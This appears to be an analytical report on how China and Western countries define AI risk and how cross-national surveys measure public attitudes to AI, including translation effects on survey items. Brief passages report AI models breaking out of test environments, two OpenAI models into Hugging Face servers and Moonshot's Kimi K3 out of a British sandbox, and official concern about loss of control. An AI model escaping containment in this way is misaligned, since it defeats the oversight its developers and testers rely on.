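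Framework 2.0 is only guidance. According to Sheehan and Singer, control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. But The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and ask developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. In July, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists this remark first. MIRI, an American research institute, compiled such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so it had no reason to include remarks that point the other way.

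Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), in the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, describes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. Qing finds it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", Qing writes, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and risks that threaten human survival might follow.

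*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is less precise than the English one. English-speaking researchers usually mean that an AI improves itself, gets better at doing so, and quickly surpasses humans by a wide margin. Some Chinese readers, jacquesthibs notes, take the phrase more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could just mean rapid progress. The rest of Qing's sentence is clear enough under either reading, because it mentions both the unexpected goals and the threat to human survival.

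It is less certain how much the essay reveals about policy. Readers may take it as the journal's own view. Qing does not ask anyone to slow down, but recommends that countries build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, before tackling harder ones. This may be sensible diplomacy, but it leaves the danger Qing finds most alarming until later.

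Qing's essay never mentions core socialist values. It differs from the national standard because Qing is writing about cooperation between states, while the standard tells companies what their chatbots may say to Chinese citizens. A reader who compared the two without knowing that both came from China might conclude that they were written under different governments.

### Can both sides be right?

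For the most part, "AI risk" names the same dangers everywhere. Together, the Chinese lists include both the dangers that Sheehan, Singer and Clark recognise and the political ones that Colville objects to, and the same institutions work on both. The Shanghai laboratory whose study impressed Clark also helped to draft the 2024 version of the 31 risks. Zhipu, whose chatbot denied that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process", was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese testing bodies that check models both for content harmful to the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals.

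In practice, China has not regulated the two kinds of danger equally. A company that wants to launch a chatbot legally there must first register it with the internet regulator and, according to Colville, meet the regulator's standards, which are mainly about content. The catastrophic dangers appear mostly in guidance, speeches and research. It would help to know whether Chinese officials have ever held back a model that met the political requirements because it was too useful for making a pathogen.

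The two sides also disagree about whether one measure is a safeguard or a danger. Colville cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who lists among the catastrophic risks of AI that authoritarian governments could use it to manipulate information and shape public opinion. For Hilton, the filters that Chinese regulators require as a safeguard are part of that danger. A bilingual glossary could make this disagreement easier to see but could not resolve it, because both sides already understand what the filters do.

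Qing, writing from the Chinese side, similarly argues that governments broadly agree AI should be people-centred and do good, but differ considerably in how they understand fairness, safety and the priority of development. As a result, they have no basis for recognising each other's systems for grading risks. A British regulator would learn little from a chatbot's certification under the Chinese standard about whether it helps people make weapons, and the Chinese regulator would not accept a British test for weapons knowledge as sufficient.

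### Defining risk from a national position

Dong Ting (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article first published in China Daily and reposted by Tsinghua CISS, argues that countries compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. In Dong's account, Americans emphasise existential risks from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthy AI, drawing on their experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance of the subject. Dong also argues that companies and academic professions tend to find the greatest risks where they have the most expertise.

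Dong contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation anyone can measure. This contrast oversimplifies the nuclear case. Physicists could calculate how many people a warhead would kill, but McNamara and his planners had to decide how much destruction was enough. The American experts now use the level they chose as the threshold for AI.

These descriptions of national attitudes are also too simple. By mid-2025 the American administration was stressing the opportunities of AI more than its safety, as Singer and colleagues note, and in 2026 a Chinese Party journal warned of an intelligence explosion. A government's interests can explain why it stresses a danger, but they cannot show whether the danger is real. Dong accepts this and says that technical research and safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. Dong would give up on a single global framework and let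 governments try competing systems of regulation and learn from each other. That might work for discrimination or copyright, where one country's mistake mostly harms its own people, but it is much riskier for a pathogen or a self-copying AI, which could cross borders before any government had learned from the mistake.

Zhong's commentary is a good example of what Dong describes. It discusses a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong explains the danger with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, and so uses the same idea of risk as many English-speaking researchers. Zhong then blames the incident on America's market-led policy. Zhong does not allow for the possibility that Chinese models could do the same, although The Straits Times reports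 that one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a British test environment that August.

Officials and analysts also see danger in other countries' models. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Singer had written in early 2025 that Chinese models without safeguards could threaten American national security. "Risk" and "threat" mean the same in both warnings and would be easy to translate, but each warning is about the other country's models.

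## What do surveys across countries find about attitudes to AI?

Pollsters have asked people about AI in dozens of countries, and they keep finding more optimism in much of Asia and more worry in the richer English-speaking countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polling, also found that people in China and India were often more positive than Americans and Britons.

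Four large surveys provide most of the recent evidence. The market research company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, and its report *The British reserve* (2026) compares Britons with the average across the 32 countries in the latest survey. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) presents the Pew Research Center's findings from 25 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 47-country survey about AI at work by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) summarises a 15-country poll by the British research firm Public First.

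| Survey | Date | Sample | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 2026 | 32 countries | Whether products and services using AI make them excited, and whether they make them nervous |
| Pew | January to June 2025 | 33,356 adults, 25 countries | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both |
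| Melbourne and KPMG | 2025 | 48,340 people, 47 countries | Whether they use AI at work and trust it there |
| Public First | June 2026 | More than 18,000 people, 15 countries | Whether AI will make society better or worse |

### Where people are excited and where they are worried

In 2026, 51 per cent of people across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed said products and services using AI made them excited, and 50 per cent said they were nervous about them. Many people probably felt both. People under 35 were the most likely to be excited (56 per cent) and the most likely to be nervous (52 per cent), according to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

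Only 29 per cent of Britons were excited about AI, eight points fewer than a year earlier, and 62 per cent were nervous. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as "anxious anglophone countries". The previous round, in spring 2025, found the most excitement in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous. In India, however, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any of the countries, while excitement rose by only two, according to Stanford HAI.

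Pew's question makes people weigh concern against excitement. These are the results for some of the 25 countries, in percentages of adults:

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
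| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

People in the Asian countries are clearly less worried than those in the United States or Australia, but hardly enthusiastic. South Korea has the smallest share of people who are mainly concerned, largely because 61 per cent are equally concerned and excited. In all 25 countries, at most three in ten people were mainly excited.

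In Public First's results, attitudes to AI varied more with a country's wealth than with its region. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson link optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunities, and pessimism in rich ones to fears for office and entry-level jobs.

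### Different questions and different people

Brazil is one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey and one of the most optimistic in Public First's. Both results could be right, since a Brazilian might dislike seeing AI spread through daily life and still expect it to help the country overall. Opinion may also have changed in the year between the two surveys.

Indonesians were among the most excited about AI in the 2025 Ipsos survey, but only 14 per cent told Pew that year that they were more excited than concerned. This gap is partly due to the questions, because someone who is both excited and nervous can agree with both Ipsos statements but has to choose the middle option in Pew's question.

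The surveys also reached different people. Ipsos recruits mainly online, as did the Melbourne and KPMG study. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including Indonesia, India, Nigeria and Brazil, and found that 43 per cent of Indonesians had heard nothing about AI. An online survey will miss many of these people. Poushter and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.81) between a country's income per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI, so the problem is worst in poorer countries.

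The difference is especially large in Nigeria. More than 80 per cent of Nigerian employees in the Melbourne and KPMG study said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Yet only 17 per cent of Nigerian adults told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, and 32 per cent had heard nothing. Employees are not typical of all adults, and Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in the online study were also disproportionately urban and educated. In data on whole populations, by contrast, more people use AI in richer countries.

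The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This is somewhat reassuring, but no adjustment can supply the opinions of people who never go online. For example, a graduate in Lagos may view AI differently from a graduate in a village without reliable electricity.

Missing answers are a further problem. About a quarter of Indians did not answer Pew's question about concern and excitement. Of those who did, 26 per cent were mainly concerned and 22 per cent mainly excited. They were still much less worried than Americans, but India's low figure for concern partly reflects people who had no opinion to give.

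The evidence on China is weaker than its frequent mention in discussions of AI optimism suggests. Pew and Public First did not survey the country, so the claim that Chinese people are unusually positive about AI relies heavily on online samples.

### How much does speaking English explain?

In August 2025, the polling company YouGov compared four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) with five in Western Europe (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). All nine are fairly rich, which removes most of the difference in wealth that complicates comparisons with India or Nigeria.

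Respondents in the English-speaking countries were still more pessimistic. Between 25 and 28 per cent thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42 per cent of Danes and 49 per cent of Spaniards. In every country the most common view was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and Britons and Australians were the most likely to think so, at 66 per cent. Among people aged 18 to 29, between 40 and 49 per cent in the English-speaking countries worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23 to 38 per cent in the other countries.

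The countries differed most over how AI had already affected job security. YouGov scored each country by subtracting the percentage who saw a negative effect from the percentage who saw a positive one. Britain scored −56, Italy +6 and Spain +10. On creative culture, Britain scored −25 and Spain +30. All nine countries, including the English-speaking ones, had positive scores for AI's effect on healthcare.

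English is an official language in Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa, but Pew found that people in all four countries were less worried about AI than people in Britain. These results don't support the idea that the English language makes people pessimistic. Pew also found that Italians were as worried as Americans, and that Spaniards were as likely as Britons to be mainly concerned. The contrast between English-speaking and Western European countries therefore depends partly on the question asked.

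The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia share news and social media as well as a language. A reader in Leeds can follow the same American news stories, podcasts and online arguments as a reader in Ohio, while a reader in Seville will see fewer of them. If much of that material is about job losses, it could make English speakers more pessimistic even if "AI" and "risk" mean the same thing to them as to other people. This is a guess, because none of the surveys measured it.

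Trust in AI regulation also differs by party. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican-leaning people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people. Poushter and colleagues found that such views depend on party or support for the governing coalition in many countries. A change of government could therefore alter a country's score even if nobody changed their mind about the technology. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp 2026), a Politico article about Public First's poll, reports that Americans worry specifically about AI's use of resources, its threat to jobs and its potential to spread misinformation.

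Researchers could start to separate these influences by comparing French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians, who share a national government and many of the same laws. If French speakers were much less worried about AI than English speakers with similar incomes, that would suggest that language or media explains the difference. Researchers would then need to ask which news people followed to distinguish the effect of language from that of media.

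### What the World Values Survey adds

The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, asks each respondent about religion, politics, family, science and much else. Unlike most polls about AI, it can therefore show how a person's view of AI fits with the rest of their outlook. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional data from its latest wave, with 40,960 respondents in 24 national samples. Interviewing began in 2024 in 16 of the countries and in 2025 in the other eight. The samples do not include China, India or Britain.

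The survey included a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, to which 19,389 respondents answered good and 14,414 answered bad. Another 4,730 had not heard of AI, and most of the rest said they did not know. After weighting, 57 per cent of those who answered good or bad thought AI was good.

Flanders and Nungsari first trained a machine-learning model to predict from people's other answers whether they thought AI was good or bad, without telling it which country they came from. The model scored 0.769, which is the probability that it rates a person who thinks AI is good as more likely to be favourable than a person who thinks it is bad. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

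The most useful question for the model was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. People who saw them as making the world better were generally more favourable to AI. Removing that question lowered the score only to 0.747, probably because other answers contain some of the same information.

They then trained a model for each country ten times, each time on a different random selection of respondents. The question about science ranked among the ten best predictors at least once in all 24 countries, and in at least half of the runs in 20 of them. No other question did so in more than five countries. The rest of each country's top ten changed so much from run to run that it is weak evidence about national character.

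A question can be a good predictor of views of AI even if the same answer goes with favourable views in some countries and unfavourable views in others. To check for this, Flanders and Nungsari grouped the countries by their people's values, leaving out views of AI. They then estimated how the chance of a favourable view changed with optimism about science, holding constant ten other measures, such as trust in institutions and distance from religious authority. The last column of the table shows the change when optimism increases by one standard deviation, a typical difference between people in the same country.

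| Group | Countries | Favourable, among those who took a side | Change with optimism about science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | Negative, but too imprecise to rely on |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | +8.0 points |
| Secular, with more emphasis on personal choice | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | +14.3 points |

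The religious-traditional countries had the most favourable view of AI and the least optimism about science, so such optimism cannot be the only reason people view AI favourably. A model trained on the other 23 countries did little or no better than chance in each of these four, which include Egypt and Indonesia, with scores below 0.55. Answers from elsewhere are therefore a poor guide to why people in these countries approve of AI.

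However, the religious-traditional countries lead the secular ones in favourable views of AI only if we leave out people who had not heard of it. These people made up 17.5 per cent of those who either took a side or had not heard of AI in the religious-traditional group, and 5.8 per cent in the secular group. If we include them, roughly 54 per cent of the religious-traditional group and 57 per cent of the secular group had a favourable view.

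Flanders and Nungsari also sorted individuals into 11 profiles by their values and social position, again without using their views of AI. The most favourable profile, at 62.2 per cent, was secular people with liberal views on private life and relatively little confidence in institutions. The least favourable, at 49.1 per cent, was religious people with restrictive views on family morality. Religion alone does not seem to explain the low figure, because another religious and morally restrictive profile, whose members were poorer and favoured redistribution, reached 60.3 per cent, well above the 54.1 per cent of the most cosmopolitan liberals.

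The profiles explain only 0.7 per cent of the variation in whether people think AI is good or bad. Two people with similar religion, politics and income can easily disagree about it, so national and cultural stereotypes are a very poor way to guess an individual's opinion.

Some values seem to be linked to different views of AI in different groups of people. Among moderately secular people with fairly open attitudes, those who were more distant from religious authority and inherited duties were more favourable to AI. Among people who trusted institutions and belonged to many civic groups, those who were more distant appeared to be less favourable, though the evidence for this was weaker. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that the first group may see AI as a step away from inherited authority, while the second may fear that it takes decisions away from accountable institutions.

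People who trust their government and people who distrust it could also both approve of AI. The first group might trust the government to manage AI, while the second might hope AI will replace corrupt officials. Both would answer that AI is good for humanity, but they would want very different things from it. The World Values Survey did not collect people's reasons, so it can't show how common either view is.

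The evidence for these differences is weaker than the evidence about science. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into profiles in three other ways, only the link with optimism about science varied reliably in strength every time. Differences in the effect of secular attitudes and of support for redistribution appeared in two of the three, and the other differences appeared in one or none. They also could not check whether the question about AI meant the same thing in every translation.

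### What people say about losing control

Public First's poll is one of the few large comparisons that cover the central fear of AI safety researchers, that humans will lose control of advanced AI. This was among respondents' most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Just over a third of respondents put the development of AI among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

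That phrase is as ambiguous as the expert definitions. It could mean a machine seizing power, as in China's Framework 2.0, or a hospital or bank depending on software that nobody can correct.

An older UK government survey had more direct questions on the subject. In nearly all the countries it covered, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI, and similar majorities worried about AI being used for cyberattacks or to help design biological weapons. In every country, most people also agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety, from 59 per cent in Japan to 76 per cent in Britain and Singapore. Singaporeans are among the most optimistic about AI in other surveys, so enthusiasm for AI evidently does not stop people from wanting safety tests.

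People can worry about losing control of AI without expecting extinction. When YouGov asked respondents in its nine countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9 to 16 per cent included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent included nuclear war. The rest may still have considered AI dangerous, since they had only three choices and an AI could do enormous damage without killing everyone.

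Comparisons across countries are rare. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, groups questions with similar meanings. Average agreement was 54 per cent in one group about extinction, which has three questions from one country, and 28 per cent in another, which has five questions from two countries. Even on a subject this narrow, the result depends heavily on what pollsters ask and where.

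"Trust" appears in far more surveys, but pollsters use the word to mean several things. Pew asked people whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos asked whether they trusted companies to protect their data and whether they trusted AI to avoid discrimination. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, treats trust in AI mainly as trust in AI brands to "do the right thing". Someone could trust the company that makes a chatbot but not the government that regulates it.

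Small changes of wording may matter even within one language. In Pew's survey, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their *country* to regulate AI effectively. In another survey, reported by Stanford HAI, 31 per cent trusted their *government* to regulate it responsibly. The samples also differed, but some Americans may well trust their country's courts and institutions while having little trust in the politicians currently running it.

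The surveys are weakest on what people understand the concepts to mean. Someone who agrees that experts should make sure AI is "safe" might be thinking of accidents, hackers, offensive answers or a machine that escapes its operators. In the questions described above, pollsters didn't ask which of these dangers respondents had in mind, or what they thought an AI system should be aligned with. Pollsters could learn more by describing cases, such as the warehouse robot that misplaces boxes but has a working stop button, and asking whether anyone has lost control. They would then know whether a Briton who is worried about AI and an Indonesian who is optimistic about it disagree about the same danger or are thinking of different ones.

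## Can survey answers given in different languages be compared?

Pollsters usually compare percentages or averages across countries. Ipsos (2026) found that AI products and services made 62 per cent of people in Britain nervous, and 52 per cent in Spain. The gap could come partly from the words rather than from a real difference in feeling, because Britons were asked about being "nervous" and Spaniards about being *nervioso*. When a survey asks several questions about the same attitude, statisticians can check for such an effect by testing measurement invariance.

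### How an attitude becomes an answer

Suppose we could measure how worried someone really is about AI on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answer to a survey question would depend partly on this worry and partly on the question:

*answer* = *intercept* + *loading* × *attitude* + *error*

The intercept is the answer we would expect from someone with no worry, and it is higher for statements that are easy to agree with. The loading is how much the answer rises when worry rises by one point. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood or a misread word.

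Imagine that people in two countries say how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that they are "alarmed" by AI. In the second country, the translator has chosen a milder word, closer to "uneasy", which raises the intercept from 1 to 2. The average worry is 5 in both countries, and the loading is 0.5. These are the average answers:

- First country: 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5
- Second country: 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5

A newspaper would report that people in the second country were more worried, although people in both countries are equally worried. Comparisons within each country would still work. If old people are two points more worried than young people in both countries, their answers will be one point higher than young people's in both.

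If the translated word is also vague, answers may follow people's real worry less closely. With a loading of 0.3, the same age gap would raise the answers by only 0.6 points. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that age mattered less in the second country.

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire relates answers to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. It has three main levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

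| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together as signs of one attitude | The general structure of people's opinions |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the attitude is linked to age, politics and so on |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the attitude |

To test this, researchers fit a statistical model to the answers from all the countries. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries and check whether the model fits much worse. If it does not, they do the same with the intercepts.

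In the example above, nobody could tell from a single question whether the extra point came from a milder word or from two more points of worry. If a survey has four questions and the countries match on three but differ on the fourth, the fourth looks suspicious. A question shows differential item functioning if people in two groups answer it differently even when they are equal on the trait being measured. Researchers look for this by matching people from the two groups on their answers to the other questions and then comparing their answers to the suspicious one.

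The method can miss a translation difference that affects all four questions. If a translator chose milder words for all of them, all four averages would rise together, just as they would if respondents were more worried.

### Nine countries on military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in the United States, mainland China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The survey began in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from studying satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

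The researchers tested whether the six ratings measured a single attitude, support for military AI, in the same way in every country. They used the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, and treated a fall of more than 0.010 as a sign that the countries differed. Forcing the loadings to be equal lowered the index only from 0.982 to 0.980, so metric invariance held. Also forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it to 0.965, so scalar invariance failed. The survey can therefore show what correlates with support for military AI in each country, but ranking countries by overall support would be unreliable.

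When Jungherr and colleagues treated support for lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate attitudes, the fall was 0.009, just inside the limit. They still advise readers to treat the country averages as approximate, which is sensible because there is no important difference between a fall of 0.009 and one of 0.011.

The test could have failed even if the translations were good. A respondent in Taiwan who reads about an automatic defence system might think of an invasion, while one in Britain might think of a distant war. They could then rate that use differently even if they understood every word the same way and had the same general attitude to military AI.

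The same survey has a clearer example of a problem that no translator could fix. Respondents said how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly, and the researchers averaged the three answers into a score for trust in major powers. The countries' names are easy to translate, but the answers in China were barely consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is usually between 0 and 1, was 0.30 there, compared with 0.58 to 0.78 elsewhere. Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.17 out of 7 and the United States 3.22, so averaging the three answers makes little sense in China.

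People who gave no opinion complicate the averages further. In France, 28.5 per cent said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China.

Destroying enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in all nine countries. This result does not depend on small differences between averages, and translation errors could have produced it only if translators had made much the same mistake in every language.

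### Did people understand "risk" alike?

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to support its military use less, but these people supported it slightly more. Each extra point on a seven-point risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, after controlling for people's views on the benefits of AI, the use of force and several other factors. An extra point on the benefits scale was associated with 0.45 points more support.

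The researchers suggest that people who find AI dangerous may still think their country needs it if its rivals are developing it. They also suggest that a high risk score may partly reflect a belief that AI is important, which may also make people think armies should use it. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with a survey that questions people only once.

The survey's risk score is people's average agreement with four statements: that AI threatens jobs, people's control over their lives, honest elections and humanity's existence. The survey did not ask people in the nine countries how risky AI was, so the score does not depend on what they meant by "risk". None of the four statements mentions war, so someone could agree with all of them and still see no reason to stop an army from using AI to study satellite images.

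Translation is unlikely to have caused the surprising result. A stronger or milder word would shift everyone's score in a country up or down, and the model accounted for such shifts by giving each country its own starting level. The link between risk and support was also fairly similar across countries. That link could still have been distorted by differences in loadings, meaning how strongly each answer reflects the attitude being measured. Jungherr and colleagues report a test of invariance only for the questions about military uses.

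A more likely source of error seems to be that some people tend to agree with statements or choose high numbers whatever the question is. They would score high on both risk and support. Confidence in the international order was also associated with 0.10 points more support, again contrary to the researchers' expectations, and all the statements on that scale were positive too. The researchers removed many people who gave the same answer to whole lists of questions, but this would not catch people with a milder tendency. Rewording half of the risk statements so that agreement meant *less* risk would help show how much this tendency affects the results.

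Translation matters more for the *average* risk scores. The researchers wrote the questionnaire in German, and translators at Ipsos put it into English and then worked from the English for the other languages. The table gives the German statements in literal translation:

| German statement | Change in English | Average, Germany | Average, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI *will* destroy many jobs and lead to high unemployment | "is likely to" | 4.49 | 5.36 |
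| Uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat to humanity | "could" | 5.03 | 5.60 |
| We risk losing control of our lives *if* AI makes more and more decisions | "as" | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| AI will let parties manipulate voters more successfully | None of importance | 5.11 | 5.28 |

People agree more easily that something could happen than that it will. The gap between Germany and the UK is largest on the two statements that became more cautious in English. Britons scored 0.48 points higher than Germans across all four statements, but only 0.23 points higher on the other two alone. The American averages follow the same pattern.

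This is an interpretation of the published wording and averages, and Jungherr and colleagues do not make the argument. Germans may really be less afraid of unemployment. The wording also cannot explain everything, because the Italian statement on the existential threat has "could" too, yet Italians averaged only 4.85 on it.

The third statement shows what can happen when translators work from a translation. The German *wenn* means "if" or "when", but the English translation uses "as", which can mean "while" or "because". The Finnish translator chose *koska*, which means "because". The Finnish statement therefore presupposes that AI is taking over decisions, while Germans could treat this as only a possibility.

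Translation can also change the meaning of the answer labels. The questionnaire for mainland China translated "strongly disagree" as *qianglie fandui* (强烈反对), which is closer to "strongly oppose". Someone who expects AI to destroy many jobs could choose that label because they oppose the job losses. The questionnaire for Taiwan uses an ordinary phrase for disagreeing. People in mainland China scored lower than people in Taiwan on the risk scale (4.56 against 5.12) and higher on the benefits scale (5.24 against 5.00). Real optimism about AI would produce this pattern, but so would people using the labels to express approval or disapproval.

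### Ethical principles in Chinese and German

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between two imaginary AI systems, instead of using agreement scales. Each person made 11 such choices. Each system had four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy or transparency, and a heading and a few short points explained each principle. The researchers used the choices to work out how much weight people gave each principle.

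Chinese participants seemed to care much less than German and Australian participants about non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm. Its weight was 0.04 in China, 0.20 in Germany and 0.36 in Australia. A weight of 0 would make it about as attractive as solidarity, the least popular principle overall. Non-maleficence ranked second in importance in Australia, third in Germany and seventh in China.

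The appendix contains the wording in all three languages. The literal translations and comments below are this report's reading of that appendix, not findings by Carroll and colleagues.

| English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | *wu eyi* (无恶意), "without malice" | *Kein Schaden*, "no harm" |
| Beneficence | *ren'ai* (仁爱), "kindness" or "benevolence" | *Gemeinwohl*, "the common good" |
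| Justice and fairness | *zhengyi yu gongping* (正义与公平), "justice and fairness" | *Recht und Fairness*, "law and fairness" |
| Freedom and autonomy | *ziyou yu zizhi* (自由与自治), "freedom and self-government" | *Freiheit und Autonomie*, "freedom and autonomy" |
| Social safety net (under "Solidarity") | *shehui anquan* (社会安全), "social safety" or "public security" | *Soziale Sicherheit*, "social security" |

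"Without malice" is a different idea from avoiding harm. A careless surgeon can injure a patient without malice, and software has no malice. Chinese writers on medical ethics usually call the principle *bu shanghai* (不伤害), "do not harm". A Chinese participant who glanced at the heading might have found it odd to advertise an AI system as free of malice, and chosen the other one.

The points under the heading correct much of this. In Chinese, as in English, they describe a system that avoids even unintentional harm and prevents misuse by bad actors. They also state that its designers gave priority to *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. The heading's effect therefore depends on how carefully people read the points below it.

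The phrase for "social safety net" contains the same word. In mainland China, the usual term for pensions, health insurance and similar support is *shehui baozhang* (社会保障), while *shehui anquan* is more likely to suggest protection from crime and disorder. The mistake probably had little effect on the results, because solidarity had a weight close to zero in every country. The word *zizhi* may matter more. It means regional self-government, as in China's "autonomous regions", whereas a person's autonomy is normally *zizhu* (自主). "Freedom and autonomy" had the lowest weight of all the principles in China.

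These words cannot explain all the differences in the Chinese results. Privacy, which has a straightforward Chinese translation, also had a much lower weight in China than in Germany or Australia. Nearly all the Chinese weights were low, which can happen when people care less about the principles or choose less consistently. Carroll and colleagues found that countries differed in one or both of these ways, but their test could not separate the two. The Chinese participants also came from a different online panel and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans.

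Researchers could test the effect of the heading with a small experiment that repeats the Chinese version but shows a random half of the participants *bu shanghai* instead of *wu eyi*. If the new heading raised the weight towards the German one, the original result was largely due to the choice of word. If the weight stayed the same, the evidence for a real difference in priorities would be stronger.

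### "Nervous" and *nervioso*

Ipsos asks only one question about nervousness and one about excitement, so we can't use the statistical tests described above on either. We can only compare the wording.

In the English survey statement, products and services using AI "make me nervous". The Spanish edition of the report uses *me ponen nervioso*, which is the obvious translation but has a broader meaning. Spanish speakers can say it of something that makes them anxious, such as an exam, and also of something that irritates them, such as a dripping tap, which an English speaker would say gets on their nerves. Someone who finds chatbots irritating but not worrying might therefore agree with the statement in Spanish but not in English.

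This should make the Spanish statement easier to agree with. Yet between 44 and 52 per cent of people agreed in the six Spanish-speaking countries, compared with 62 to 67 per cent in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If some Spanish speakers agreed because they were irritated rather than nervous, the real gap in nervousness is larger than the published one.

The Spanish for "excited" is less consistent. The statement uses *me entusiasman*, "fill me with enthusiasm", but the report's summary uses *emocionado*, which can mean "excited" or "moved", as at a wedding. Respondents may have seen either, because a published report does not always reproduce the questionnaire's exact words. Excitement ranged from 43 per cent in Argentina to 65 per cent in Peru, a difference that a shared translation could not explain.

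Nervousness varies much less among countries that share a language. A difference between "nervous" and its translations could cause this, but so could shared news and social media. Changes over time within a country are easier to interpret because, if Ipsos keeps the wording the same, a translation that is too strong or too mild affects every year equally. The eight-point fall in excitement in Germany between 2025 and 2026 is therefore better evidence about Germans than the difference between Germany and Spain in either year.

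### Better translations

The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which one person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two versions. Carroll and colleagues did this for both Chinese and German, with a second round where they were not satisfied, but "without malice" still survived. A back-translator who sees a clumsy heading above a sensible explanation may guess what the author meant and write "non-maleficence", which hides the problem. Back-translation is also biased toward literal translations, such as *Me ponen nervioso*, which would always come back as "make me nervous".

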